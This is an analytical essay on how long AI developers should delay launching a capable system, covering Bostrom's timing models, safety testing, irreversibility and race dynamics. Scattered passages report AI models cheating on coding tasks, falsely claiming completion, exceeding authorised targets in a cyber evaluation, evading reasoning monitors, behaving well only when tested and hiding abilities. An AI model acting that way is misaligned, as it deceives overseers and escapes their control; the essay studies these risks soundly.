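Each time progress on safety slows, another year of work reduces the risk by less, so the acceptable risk jumps. After the very fast phase, the risk of launching is 13.9%, which is above the 8% that is acceptable while progress is still fast, so the developer should keep waiting. A year later, progress has slowed again and the acceptable risk has risen to 32%. The risk of launching is then 10.5%, so the developer should launch. The best delay is therefore 1.3 years. Bostrom gets the same figure from his fuller model, which includes discounting, better lives after the launch and risk aversion.

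He works out eight scenarios with that model. In the four below, the moderate rate is 5% a year both before and after capability. The starting risk is what launch risk would be with today's safety methods.

| Time until capability | Hold from 5% | Hold from 20% | Hold from 50% | Hold from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 5 years |
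| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the holds last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because progress slows at those points. Holds are shorter when capability is further away, since safety research has had longer to lower the risk. If the moderate rate is 10% and capability is 20 years away, the best hold is never more than 3.6 months, even if the risk starts at 99%.

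The background hazard might also change when the system becomes capable. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be for the worse, because nearly finished systems could help people make weapons, while new medicines would still need trials. If the death rate doubled, the hold from 20% in the first row would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

### Why hurry first and hold afterwards

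Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build a capable system quickly and then hold it briefly before launch, because a year just after the system becomes capable removes much more risk than a year before. In the scenario where capability is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, a developer who doesn't hurry launches after 5.8 years, at a risk of 9.4%. If the developer could skip the five years and hold for 1.3 years instead, the launch would come four and a half years sooner, at a risk of 10.5%. In the model, waiting those extra four and a half years lowers the launch risk by only about one percentage point, and about a tenth of the people now alive would die in that time.

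Real developers can't skip development, but they can speed it up or slow it down. Under the model, speed is better in this scenario for starting risks of up to 50%. At 80% or more, taking the full five years is better, because so much risk remains that even moderate progress is worth waiting for.

Bostrom also thinks that pausing before a system is capable could backfire. People might conclude that the pause had been pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might also advance abruptly when the pause ended.

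### The case against hurrying

The advice depends on counting only people now alive. Damon Binder's rule, which counts only humanity's survival, gives a very different answer for the same phases. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a developer whose system is ready today with a launch risk of 20% should wait 33 years, until the risk is 4.7%. If development takes another five years, the risk reaches 4.7% 25 years from today. Having the system ready now would therefore delay the launch by almost eight years, because a developer who waits this long ends up in the very slow phase, where a year of work removes 2% of the risk, while each year of development would have removed 5%.

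The fast phase may also not exist. Bostrom gives reasons to expect one, but his rates are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose work on the finished system reduces the risk no faster than before, by 5% a year. Under his basic rule, a developer who had hurried would then launch immediately at a risk of 20%, because that is below the acceptable 32%. One who had taken the five years would launch at 15.5%. Researchers may also learn most of what the final system could teach them from the models just before it, since AI companies release new ones every few months. Much of the fast progress would then come before the final system is capable, and a hold would add less.

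Holding back a release does not remove the risk of using the system internally, because the fast phase relies on running the system, probably in many copies, to do research. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later designed a new safety test with the incident in mind. In the first scenario, a hold of 1.3 years raises the chance of success from 80% to almost 90%. If studying the system carried a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe, the hold would raise that chance of success only to 86%.

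Finally, the developer may not manage to hold back a finished system, because it could earn money from its first day and a rival might release one sooner. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of one another, which is much less than 1.3 years. With a hold of only 3.6 months, a developer who hurried would launch with a 13.9% risk, compared with 10.8% for one who spent five years on development. Hurrying then adds about three percentage points to the risk instead of one, and four and a half if there is no hold at all.

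### If alignment is easy, hard, or not solvable in time

The phases describe how progress might change over time, but its overall pace depends on how hard alignment is. In 2023, Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it could be, and chose to prepare for all three.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient to align the system. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Launch risk might then be only 1% on the first day, and under Bostrom's model it would be best to launch at once. Even under Binder's rule, the hold would be only about seven months if the risk fell by 10% a year. People could still misuse the system, but more alignment research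 would do little to prevent that.

Waiting is worth the most if alignment is hard but solvable with enough work. With a starting risk of 50% and steady safety progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's basic rule gives a delay of more than nine years. When he divides progress into phases, the delay falls to between one and four years for a system that is ready today, because so much of the progress comes early.

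In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. The company also considers a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers work on safety. A delay of a year or two by a single developer would achieve little in either case.

Bostrom's fuller model supports this only when the risk is extreme. If safety research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch if the risk is 80%, but to launch immediately if it is 50%. The second result assumes that this system is the only way to escape ordinary death. Holden Karnofsky's *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century* considers the possibility that people could look for a different way to build AI if alignment proved intractable for systems based on deep learning,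 the method behind today's AI. A launch that looks reasonable when the only alternative is to wait forever looks much worse if a safer design might be available in 20 years.

The difficulty of alignment also affects what to do before AI can automate science and technology. Karnofsky points out that good evidence that alignment is very hard would be a reason to push for caution and coordination, while good evidence that it is easier would be a reason to speed up the developers most likely to use AI wisely. Guessing wrong in either direction could do serious harm. He was bothered that he couldn't easily describe even a hypothetical experiment that would make him confident an AI system was safe.

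Anthropic argued that such experiments are hard to design because the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until someone builds a very powerful system. It concluded that developers should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they are not. But it also argued that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, which somebody has to build. Building them does little harm if alignment is easy, but could cause the catastrophe that the research is meant to prevent if alignment is nearly impossible.

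Anthropic's more recent *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) opens by asking how alignment research can keep up with AI models that help develop their successors. It suggests that the main bottleneck may shift from generating ideas to checking that the results are sound. Anthropic has had difficulty with such checking in its own safety assessments. Two teams reviewed a pilot report on the risks from its models, and both agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

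### How fast safety research is advancing

The best evidence of rapid progress comes from experiments in which AI did the research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude worked on a small version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors. A weak model had to teach a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 23% in a week, and the copies of Claude reached 97% after five more days. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

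The August study by Chen and colleagues covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents found training methods that reduced all ten and also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not seen. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

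In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment test. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. If weaker models can reliably align stronger ones, each generation could help make the next one safe. But the test covered only the same ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains last through further training on other tasks.

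They also warn that agents can't work on a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Some failures may be too rare to show up in tests, and others may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research that looks successful but is wrong. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29%. People can catch many of these errors now, but training AI to produce research that reviewers approve of tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. AI systems that share training data are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous system one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand, but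 if the errors have the same cause, all three could miss it one time in ten. A developer who wrongly treated the tests as independent would be far too confident, and might end a hold because its estimate of launch risk had fallen even though the true risk had not.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that safety can improve by one measure and worsen by another. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring works, compared with earlier models. Yet OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model. Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack, while the previous model did so 48% of the time.

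OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors largely in tests that told it to try, which makes the loss of monitorability less alarming in one respect. But when a model's reasoning is harder to read, it is also harder to find out why the model behaved well in a test, and the fast phase depends on researchers being able to study the finished system closely. Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly, so that more of the computation can happen without appearing in the text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were mainly worried about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

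None of these results can be converted into a yearly fall in launch risk, because nobody knows how much of the risk comes from failures that researchers can already measure. Suppose launch risk is 20% and automated researchers eliminate every measurable failure within a month. If those failures account for half of the risk, it falls to 10%, but if they account for a tenth, it falls only to 18%. Either way, further progress would depend on finding and fixing failures that nobody can yet measure, and success on the ten measurable ones that Chen and colleagues studied is weak evidence of how quickly researchers could do that. The decline in Astra's monitorability isn't enough to estimate the rate either, since it concerns one way of checking one family of models. The decline could make the remaining failures harder to find, but researchers may develop other ways to look for them.

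## Deciding when dates and risks are uncertain

To apply any of these rules, a developer needs to know when the system will be ready and how dangerous it would be to launch, and nobody knows either. Uncertainty about the date mostly affects what people should prepare in advance, and uncertainty about the risk affects how the developer should decide once the system exists.

### Early and late arrival

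Suppose launch risk would be 50% with today's safety methods, and safety work reduces it by 10% a year whether or not the system exists yet. The acceptable launch risk under Bostrom's basic rule is then 18.6%, which takes about 9.4 years to reach. The table compares a system that arrives in 2 years with one that arrives in 12.

| | Arrives in 2 years | Arrives in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch risk on arrival | 40.5% | 14% |
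| Best hold | 7.4 years | None |
| Life expectancy if the developer can't hold | 794 years | 901 years |
| Life expectancy with the best hold | 910 years | 901 years |

The ability to hold adds about 115 years to average life expectancy if the system comes early, and nothing if it comes late. Even with only a 10% chance of early arrival, it would add more than an expected 11 years of life per person. A short hold provides a good part of the benefit. In the early case, the first year of holding adds 34 years of life expectancy, while the seventh adds fewer than three.

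A developer who planned for the average date, 7 years from now, would intend to hold the system for 2.4 years before deploying it. That delay would be too short if the system arrived in 2 years and unnecessary if it arrived in 12. Sticking to the plan would reduce life expectancy by about 46 years in the early case and 19 in the late one.

The contrast is weaker if safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study, as in Bostrom's phases, but a system that arrives early should still be held longer before deployment than one that arrives late.

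A developer must prepare in advance to be able to delay deployment. It must be able to survive without the revenue, protect the system from theft, and have tests it trusts. It probably also needs an agreement with rivals or a government that can restrain them. If these preparations take 18 months and start today, they will be finished six months before the early date. If the developer waits to see which case it is in, it will start preparing when the system is finished and everyone involved wants to sell it.

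Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, make a similar argument about governments in *Radical Optionality*. They advise against heavy regulation now but want governments to build the capacity to regulate later. Their proposals include reporting requirements for leading developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of new models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They think these would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, so the cost would fall mainly on taxpayers.

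This advice works well across the range of dates, since a testing office that opens ten years early wastes some salaries, while one that opens a year late may be useless. But Winter and Bullock also say that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly will justify its cost. That would be true if governments could tell which measures improve the odds. A reporting rule that takes up safety researchers' time with paperwork could make the odds slightly worse, and with stakes this high, even that would be a strong reason not to adopt it.

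### What a test is worth

Now suppose the system is ready, but the developer doesn't know how dangerous it is. Launch risk is equally likely to be 5% or 80%, and it falls by 10% a year in either case. If the developer has to choose a date without learning more, it should use the average risk, 42.5%, and wait 7.8 years. With a perfect test, it could launch at once if the risk is 5% and wait 13.8 years if it is 80%.

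| | Life expectancy if risk starts at 5% | Life expectancy if risk starts at 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 7.8 years in both cases | 1,133 years | 755 years | 944 years |
| Perfect test at the start | 1,330 years | 818 years | 1,074 years |

The test adds 130 years on average because 7.8 years is the wrong wait for both the safe system and the dangerous one. No other fixed date would do better, since any date that suits one system is wrong for the other. About three-quarters of the gain comes from not delaying the safe system, although people usually defend safety tests as a way to stop dangerous launches. If the test took a year to run, waiting for it would still add 118 years.

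The gain from testing depends on what people value, and it is largest for those in a hurry to deploy AI. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best fixed plan under Damon Binder's rule, which counts only humanity's survival, is to wait 36 years. A perfect test would raise the chance of survival only from 95.5% to 96.2%, because a developer who waits that long would remove nearly all the AI risk anyway.

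Real tests make mistakes, so suppose a system's chance of failing the test equals its launch risk. The safer system then passes 95% of the time and the dangerous one 20%. After one pass, the average risk falls from 42.5% to 18.0%, just low enough to launch. After one failure, it rises to 76%, and the best wait is 13.3 years. This policy gives a life expectancy of about 1,012 years, so a single unreliable test provides about half the benefit of a perfect one. However, about one in six systems that pass would be the dangerous kind, which has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe.

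A test can also do harm if the developer trusts it too much. Suppose the dangerous system recognises that it is being tested and behaves well, so it always passes. A developer who believed the test was perfect would launch at once whether the system was safe or dangerous, and life expectancy would fall to 805 years, compared with 944 if the developer waited. Trusting the test completely is already worse than ignoring it when the dangerous system can pass almost half the time.

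### Repeated tests

Bostrom has a fuller model of imperfect tests. The developer starts with seven equally likely values for launch risk, from 1% to 99%. Safety work lowers the risk in the same phases as before, and the developer runs a new test each time the remaining risk falls by another fifth. The chance of failing a test is again equal to the current risk. Bostrom then computes the best policy, which specifies whether to launch or wait at every date, for every possible record of passes and failures.

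If the system is ready today and moderate progress is 5% a year, the average wait under the policy is 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1%, 4.9 years when it is 50%, and 8.9 years when it is 99%. The developer never learns the true risk, but a dangerous system keeps failing tests, which keeps delaying its launch. The next table compares this policy with the best fixed wait in four of Bostrom's eight scenarios.

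| System ready | Moderate progress each year | Wait: fixed, then average with tests | Launch risk: fixed, then with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5% | 3.9 years, 5.1 years | 22.9%, 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Today | 10% | 6.3 years, 4.2 years | 15.4%, 16.9% | 3.0% |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 years, 3.0 years | 15.1%, 11.5% | 1.7% |
| In 20 years | 10% | 3.6 months, 3 months | 4.2%, 4.2% | 0.1% |

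(Bostrom's text applies the seven starting values to the day the system becomes capable, but the published risks for the later dates match only if the values apply today.)

In the second row, testing raises the average risk at launch but still leaves people better off, because systems that pass can launch years sooner. A regulator who judged the testing programme only by the risk of the systems it approved would consider it a failure.

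The gains are small partly because the tests are rare and crude. Once progress has slowed to 5% a year, removing another fifth of the risk takes more than four years, so the developer waits that long for the next result. The tests also can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Better or more frequent tests would be worth more, and Bostrom adds that real tests could show researchers what to fix, which his model leaves out. On the other hand, he assumes the developer knows exactly how often each kind of system fails, which no developer knows about a system more capable than any it has tested.

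### Launches that cannot be undone

The case for waiting to learn more depends on whether the developer can reverse a launch. Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing $100 billion of benefits, and a 20% chance of doing $300 billion of damage. Launching today is worth $20 billion on average. If a year's delay would reveal whether the technology is harmless and cost a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth $72 billion, because the developer would launch only a harmless technology. But if the developer could withdraw a harmful one after only $30 billion of damage, launching today would be worth $74 billion, slightly more than waiting. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open the option value, and it is large only when the alternative is hard to reverse.

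In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this idea to a technology that can spread through the whole economy. Each sector can keep the old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

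Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and the disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to appear on average. By the paper's formula, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology when

yearly gain from adopting > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

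Sectors with the least to lose therefore adopt the new technology first. With a 50% chance of being stuck and damages of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology can spread more slowly for two reasons. First, they assume that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Second, when growth is fast, most of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a delay of a few decades loses little of it, while an irreversible disaster loses a great deal. Their formula also implies that adoption of the faster-growing technology starts sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, and only later falls behind. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than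 the output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

A delay of forty or sixty years is far longer than Bostrom recommends, mainly because the two models count different losses from delay. Acemoglu and Lensman count lost output, discounted at 4% a year, and leave out deaths during the delay. Their method also works only if the technology's growth rate is below the discount rate, so it can't describe growth of 30% a year.

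They also assume that society learns at the same speed however widely people use the technology. This is reasonable for harms that researchers could spot from a few early users, such as new kinds of fraud. It fits launch risk poorly, because if the danger comes from the launch itself, the developer learns nothing about it from years without harm before the launch.

Firms are likely to move faster than the model's best path, because others would suffer part of the damage. In one example, firms treat damage of five times output as if it were about 2.2 times, and by the paper's formula they all adopt the slower-growing technology roughly a decade too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or letting low-damage sectors choose freely while barring the others until the technology has a safer record. They see the European Union's AI Act, which places stricter rules on high-risk uses,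 as a step in this direction. But a ban by sector does little about a system that automates research, since the riskiest use may be inside the company that built it.

### Learning by releasing

If people learn about harms only by using the technology, faster adoption can be better than delay, the economist Joshua Gans argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). Regulators then learn nothing from a delay that postpones the benefits, while faster adoption reveals problems sooner. Gans finds the case for faster adoption even stronger when adoption is potentially reversible. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

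OpenAI has long defended its releases in a similar way, under the name "iterative deployment". The company argues that releasing a series of gradually stronger models, rather than a single model after years of secret work, gives people and institutions time to adjust and shows developers how users misuse each model before the next one is ready. This argument has some merit, because no laboratory can imitate hundreds of millions of users, some of whom are trying to break the system.

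How much a gradual release helps depends on whether the harm grows with the number of users. In the earlier example of the $100 billion technology, launching to everyone is worth $20 billion. Suppose that waiting reveals nothing, and the developer first releases the technology to a tenth of users for a year. If this does a tenth of the damage when the technology is harmful, the trial is worth about $67 billion. But if even the small release can do the full $300 billion of damage, the trial is worth only $13 billion, less than a full launch, because the developer takes the whole risk for a tenth of the first year's benefit.

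Misinformation and job losses mostly grow with use, so gradual release is a good way to learn about them. A misaligned research system could take over its developer's computers without being widely used, because one copy in one data centre might be enough. Good behaviour while a system is weak or closely watched is also little evidence of how it would behave with more power. Gradual release therefore makes most sense for models that people can still withdraw, and a developer can use what it learns from them to design better tests for later ones. The chance to learn is a weak reason to release a system whose failure nobody could correct.

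### Planning when the date could be next year or 2060

Toby Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI covers almost a century. In his essay for Forethought, he warns against two mistakes in planning under such uncertainty, both of which he considers common in government. One is to plan around whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also think it may not erupt. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, which probably won't happen until the transformation has begun and only crude responses remain.

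Ord recommends hedging towards early arrival, giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. This fits the example of the two arrival dates, where all the value of being able to hold comes from the early case. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little in this way. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do it too much, and that some are in effect betting on an early date.

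If transformative AI comes in 2035 or later, the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead, and the main technology may have changed. Ord therefore advises people to be less enthusiastic about plans tailored to today's leaders, and less willing to compromise their values to win those leaders' favour. For example, if an agreement to hold off depends on four named companies, it could be worthless by then. He also worries that people who warn of one particular year will lose credibility if nothing happens that year. Bostrom lists the same danger for people who call for a pause, if the pause never happens and no catastrophe follows.

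Some valuable work takes many years to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to write and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Whether to write it also depends on the alternatives, because safety work may be worth more now, while few people are doing it. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

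He told Wiblin that people should specialise, with some preparing for the next two years and others for the 2040s, so that the community covers the range instead of everyone making the same bet. Being able to hold a system back before launch also makes slow work more useful. Safety research that needs eight years will come too late if the system arrives in two years and launches at once. With a 7.4-year hold, the research would be ready more than a year before the launch.

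### Tying action to what a system can do

One way to prepare without agreeing on a date is to tie action to capabilities instead of years. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky argued for "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will either have certain protections in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help from it.

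Someone who expects research automation in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can sign the same commitment. The sceptic gives up very little, because the demanding requirements apply only if the capability appears. Signatories must also decide what evidence would make them stop before they have a finished product that could earn money. In principle, the commitment could also protect against endless delay by specifying which results are good enough to launch. Bostrom compares one way such delay could happen to a swimmer who decides to go in, finds the water cold, and puts it off every time the moment comes.

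A model can pass a threshold without its developer noticing. Suppose the developer tests its models every six months, while the length of the tasks they can do doubles every four. That length would grow almost threefold between tests, so the developer would have to set its warning threshold at about a third of the dangerous level. Testers may also miss some of what a model can do, or users may find ways to draw out more after release. A model could also hide an ability. And if the developer tests only before public release, the model may already have been doing research inside the company for months.

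Developers can also rewrite their commitments, and some already have. A change can be justified, since a threshold written years in advance may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Bostrom thinks that allowing deployment only once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that officials would struggle to specify the criteria precisely enough. For this reason, Winter and Bullock want rules that officials can revise quickly. But this also makes the rules easier to weaken, and the pressure to weaken them will be greatest when a valuable model fails to meet them.

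Ignoring a failed test does as much damage as missing a danger. If the developer in the earlier example launched anyway after half of the bad results, life expectancy would be about 939 years, even though the test was perfect. That is slightly less than if the developer had waited 7.8 years without testing.

It might help to let a developer tighten a threshold alone but require an outside body's consent to loosen one. The default matters too. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause ends automatically, whereas a moratorium stays until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. Similarly, an inconclusive test leads to a launch if the rule is to launch unless someone proves danger, but to a delay if the rule is to hold until someone shows that the risk is acceptable. Holding is the safer default when a launch is irreversible and a dangerous system can pass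 the test, but a single developer can keep to it only while its lead lasts.

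## Competing developers and the holds of 2026

A developer whose rivals are years behind can hold back a system for as long as its test results justify it, but one whose rivals are only months behind faces what Holden Karnofsky calls the deployment problem. Deploying a powerful system too soon may cause a global catastrophe, while waiting too long may let someone less careful deploy a dangerous system first. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which one explosion could kill all the runners. He would find the situation nerve-racking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, because some developers might skip the extra effort.

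In 2022 he worked out what a leading developer should do by imagining a company that could build transformative AI within a year and had a lead of six months to two years. Until the company has a system it can trust, it should spend its lead on alignment research and on measuring the danger, and protect its models from theft. It should share safety methods widely but withhold information that would help careless developers build faster. It should also seek deals with its rivals, including mergers.

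Once the company has a system that is powerful and safe, Karnofsky wants it deployed urgently. Safe AI could find security holes before attackers do, speed up alignment research, and help governments detect dangerous projects elsewhere. If this did not contain careless developers, governments might have to stop them with cyberattacks or military threats. As a last resort, the company might deploy a system that could cause a catastrophe, because others were about to deploy something worse. Karnofsky sets a high bar for this, since people in that position would tend to think the world would be better off if they went first.

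His advice assumes that the company really is more careful than its rivals. Companies have to judge this for themselves, and several could each conclude that they are the most careful.

### How a race erodes precautions

Competition can reduce safety even if every developer wants to avoid a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

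If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each cuts its precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra danger. The resulting safety level is s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping all precautions.

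| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

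The more surprising result is that information increases the danger. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a leader with almost no lead takes almost no precautions. Today's leading AI companies are at most a few months apart and publish their models' test scores, so their situation is closest to the last column.

Enmity is easier to change than technology. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest joint projects and shared discoveries. Karnofsky suggests that companies could own shares in one another, which would make a rival's success less of a loss. But the teams in the model choose their precautions only once and can't make agreements or respond when a rival slows down.

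### How a rival shortens the hold

The timing rules for a single developer need one more term when someone else might launch first. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. As before, p is the developer's launch risk and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, so another year of safety work adds about r × p to the chance of success. A rival with a fixed launch risk q may deploy at any time, at a yearly rate h, and the chance that it goes first takes away about h × (q − p). The developer should therefore wait as long as

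r × p > h × (q − p)

and deploy once its own risk has fallen to

p* = hq / (h + r)

In the table, the developer's risk starts at 20% and halves every year, so r is 0.69.

| Rival expected in | Acceptable risk if the rival's is 40% | Hold if the rival's risk is 40% | Hold if the rival's risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | None | 9 months |
| 2 years | 17% | 3 months | 15 months |
| 4 years | 11% | 11 months | 23 months |
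| 10 years | 5% | 2 years | 3 years |

An agreement that slows the rival down lowers h and lengthens the justified hold. If it raised the expected wait for the rival's launch from one year to four, the developer could hold for 11 months instead of launching at once. Sharing safety methods could help almost as much, because being beaten by a safer rival does less harm. Halving the rival's risk adds a year to most of the holds.

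Distrust has the opposite effect and makes developers launch sooner. Suppose two developers both have a launch risk of 20%, but each believes the other's is 40% and expects the other to launch within a year, so both launch immediately. If they had known the truth, each would have had reason to wait nine months, by which time its risk would have fallen to 12%.

These holds also depend on rapid safety progress. If the developer's risk fell by only 10% a year, a careless rival expected in ten years would justify a hold of just three months. Counting deaths during the wait, as in Bostrom's basic rule, would shorten the 11-month hold to about eight months.

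### Whether rivals would slow down too

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, doubts that every developer would slow down as long as the others did. If they all would, they would mainly need a way to trust one another. But in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argues that too many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. He thinks these people would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly.

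Karnofsky therefore thinks a careful company can do more good at the frontier, where it can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy. He has a large financial stake in this conclusion, since his wife co-founded Anthropic. Even with careful companies at the frontier, he sees no way to get risk really low without government rules that bind everyone.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the benefit of staying ahead. Companies in a fierce race have reason to put most of their people and AI systems into improving capabilities, which leaves less labour for safety research. Some safety methods also work only within a certain range of capabilities, which a racing company will leave sooner.

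In models of two competing firms, both may hold back under some conditions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm can pause, race or develop at any speed in between. Once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms have more reason to hold back when safety research advances faster, the danger is greater or they are more patient. At intermediate levels of danger, they might settle into either racing or holding back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

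In this model, two equally advanced firms will pause if they are only a little beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause, because building quickly might take the firms so far beyond what is safe that neither would be willing to stop.

Each firm also has to know whether the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. When they can't monitor one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, with each firm holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. Better information does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it helps here because firms can respond to each other's restraint. Inspectors who confirm that a rival's training has stopped are therefore more useful than rankings of the firms' models.

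People also seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing which round would be the last. Falling behind led them to choose unsafe development more often. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that a developer that has just lost its lead needs watching.

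### What a common rule could change

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing labs move than they would if one rule applied to all of them. The model covers the period from the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
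|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The other rows follow from the labs' incentives. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, but gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier and a better chance of leading the market. A racing lab therefore accepts another month's delay only if the safety gain is 33 times what would justify the delay under a common rule.

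Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on choices that could easily have been different. He set the strength of competition so that the labs would race as fast as he had assumed. If safety research achieved nothing, labs wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The common rule also maximises the labs' own payoffs, which leave out the deaths of people waiting for new medicines. The 69-month figure therefore doesn't establish how long a hold should last.

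If a single lab adopts a slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than if the same limit applied to every lab. A promise by every lab to slow down wouldn't last without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it.

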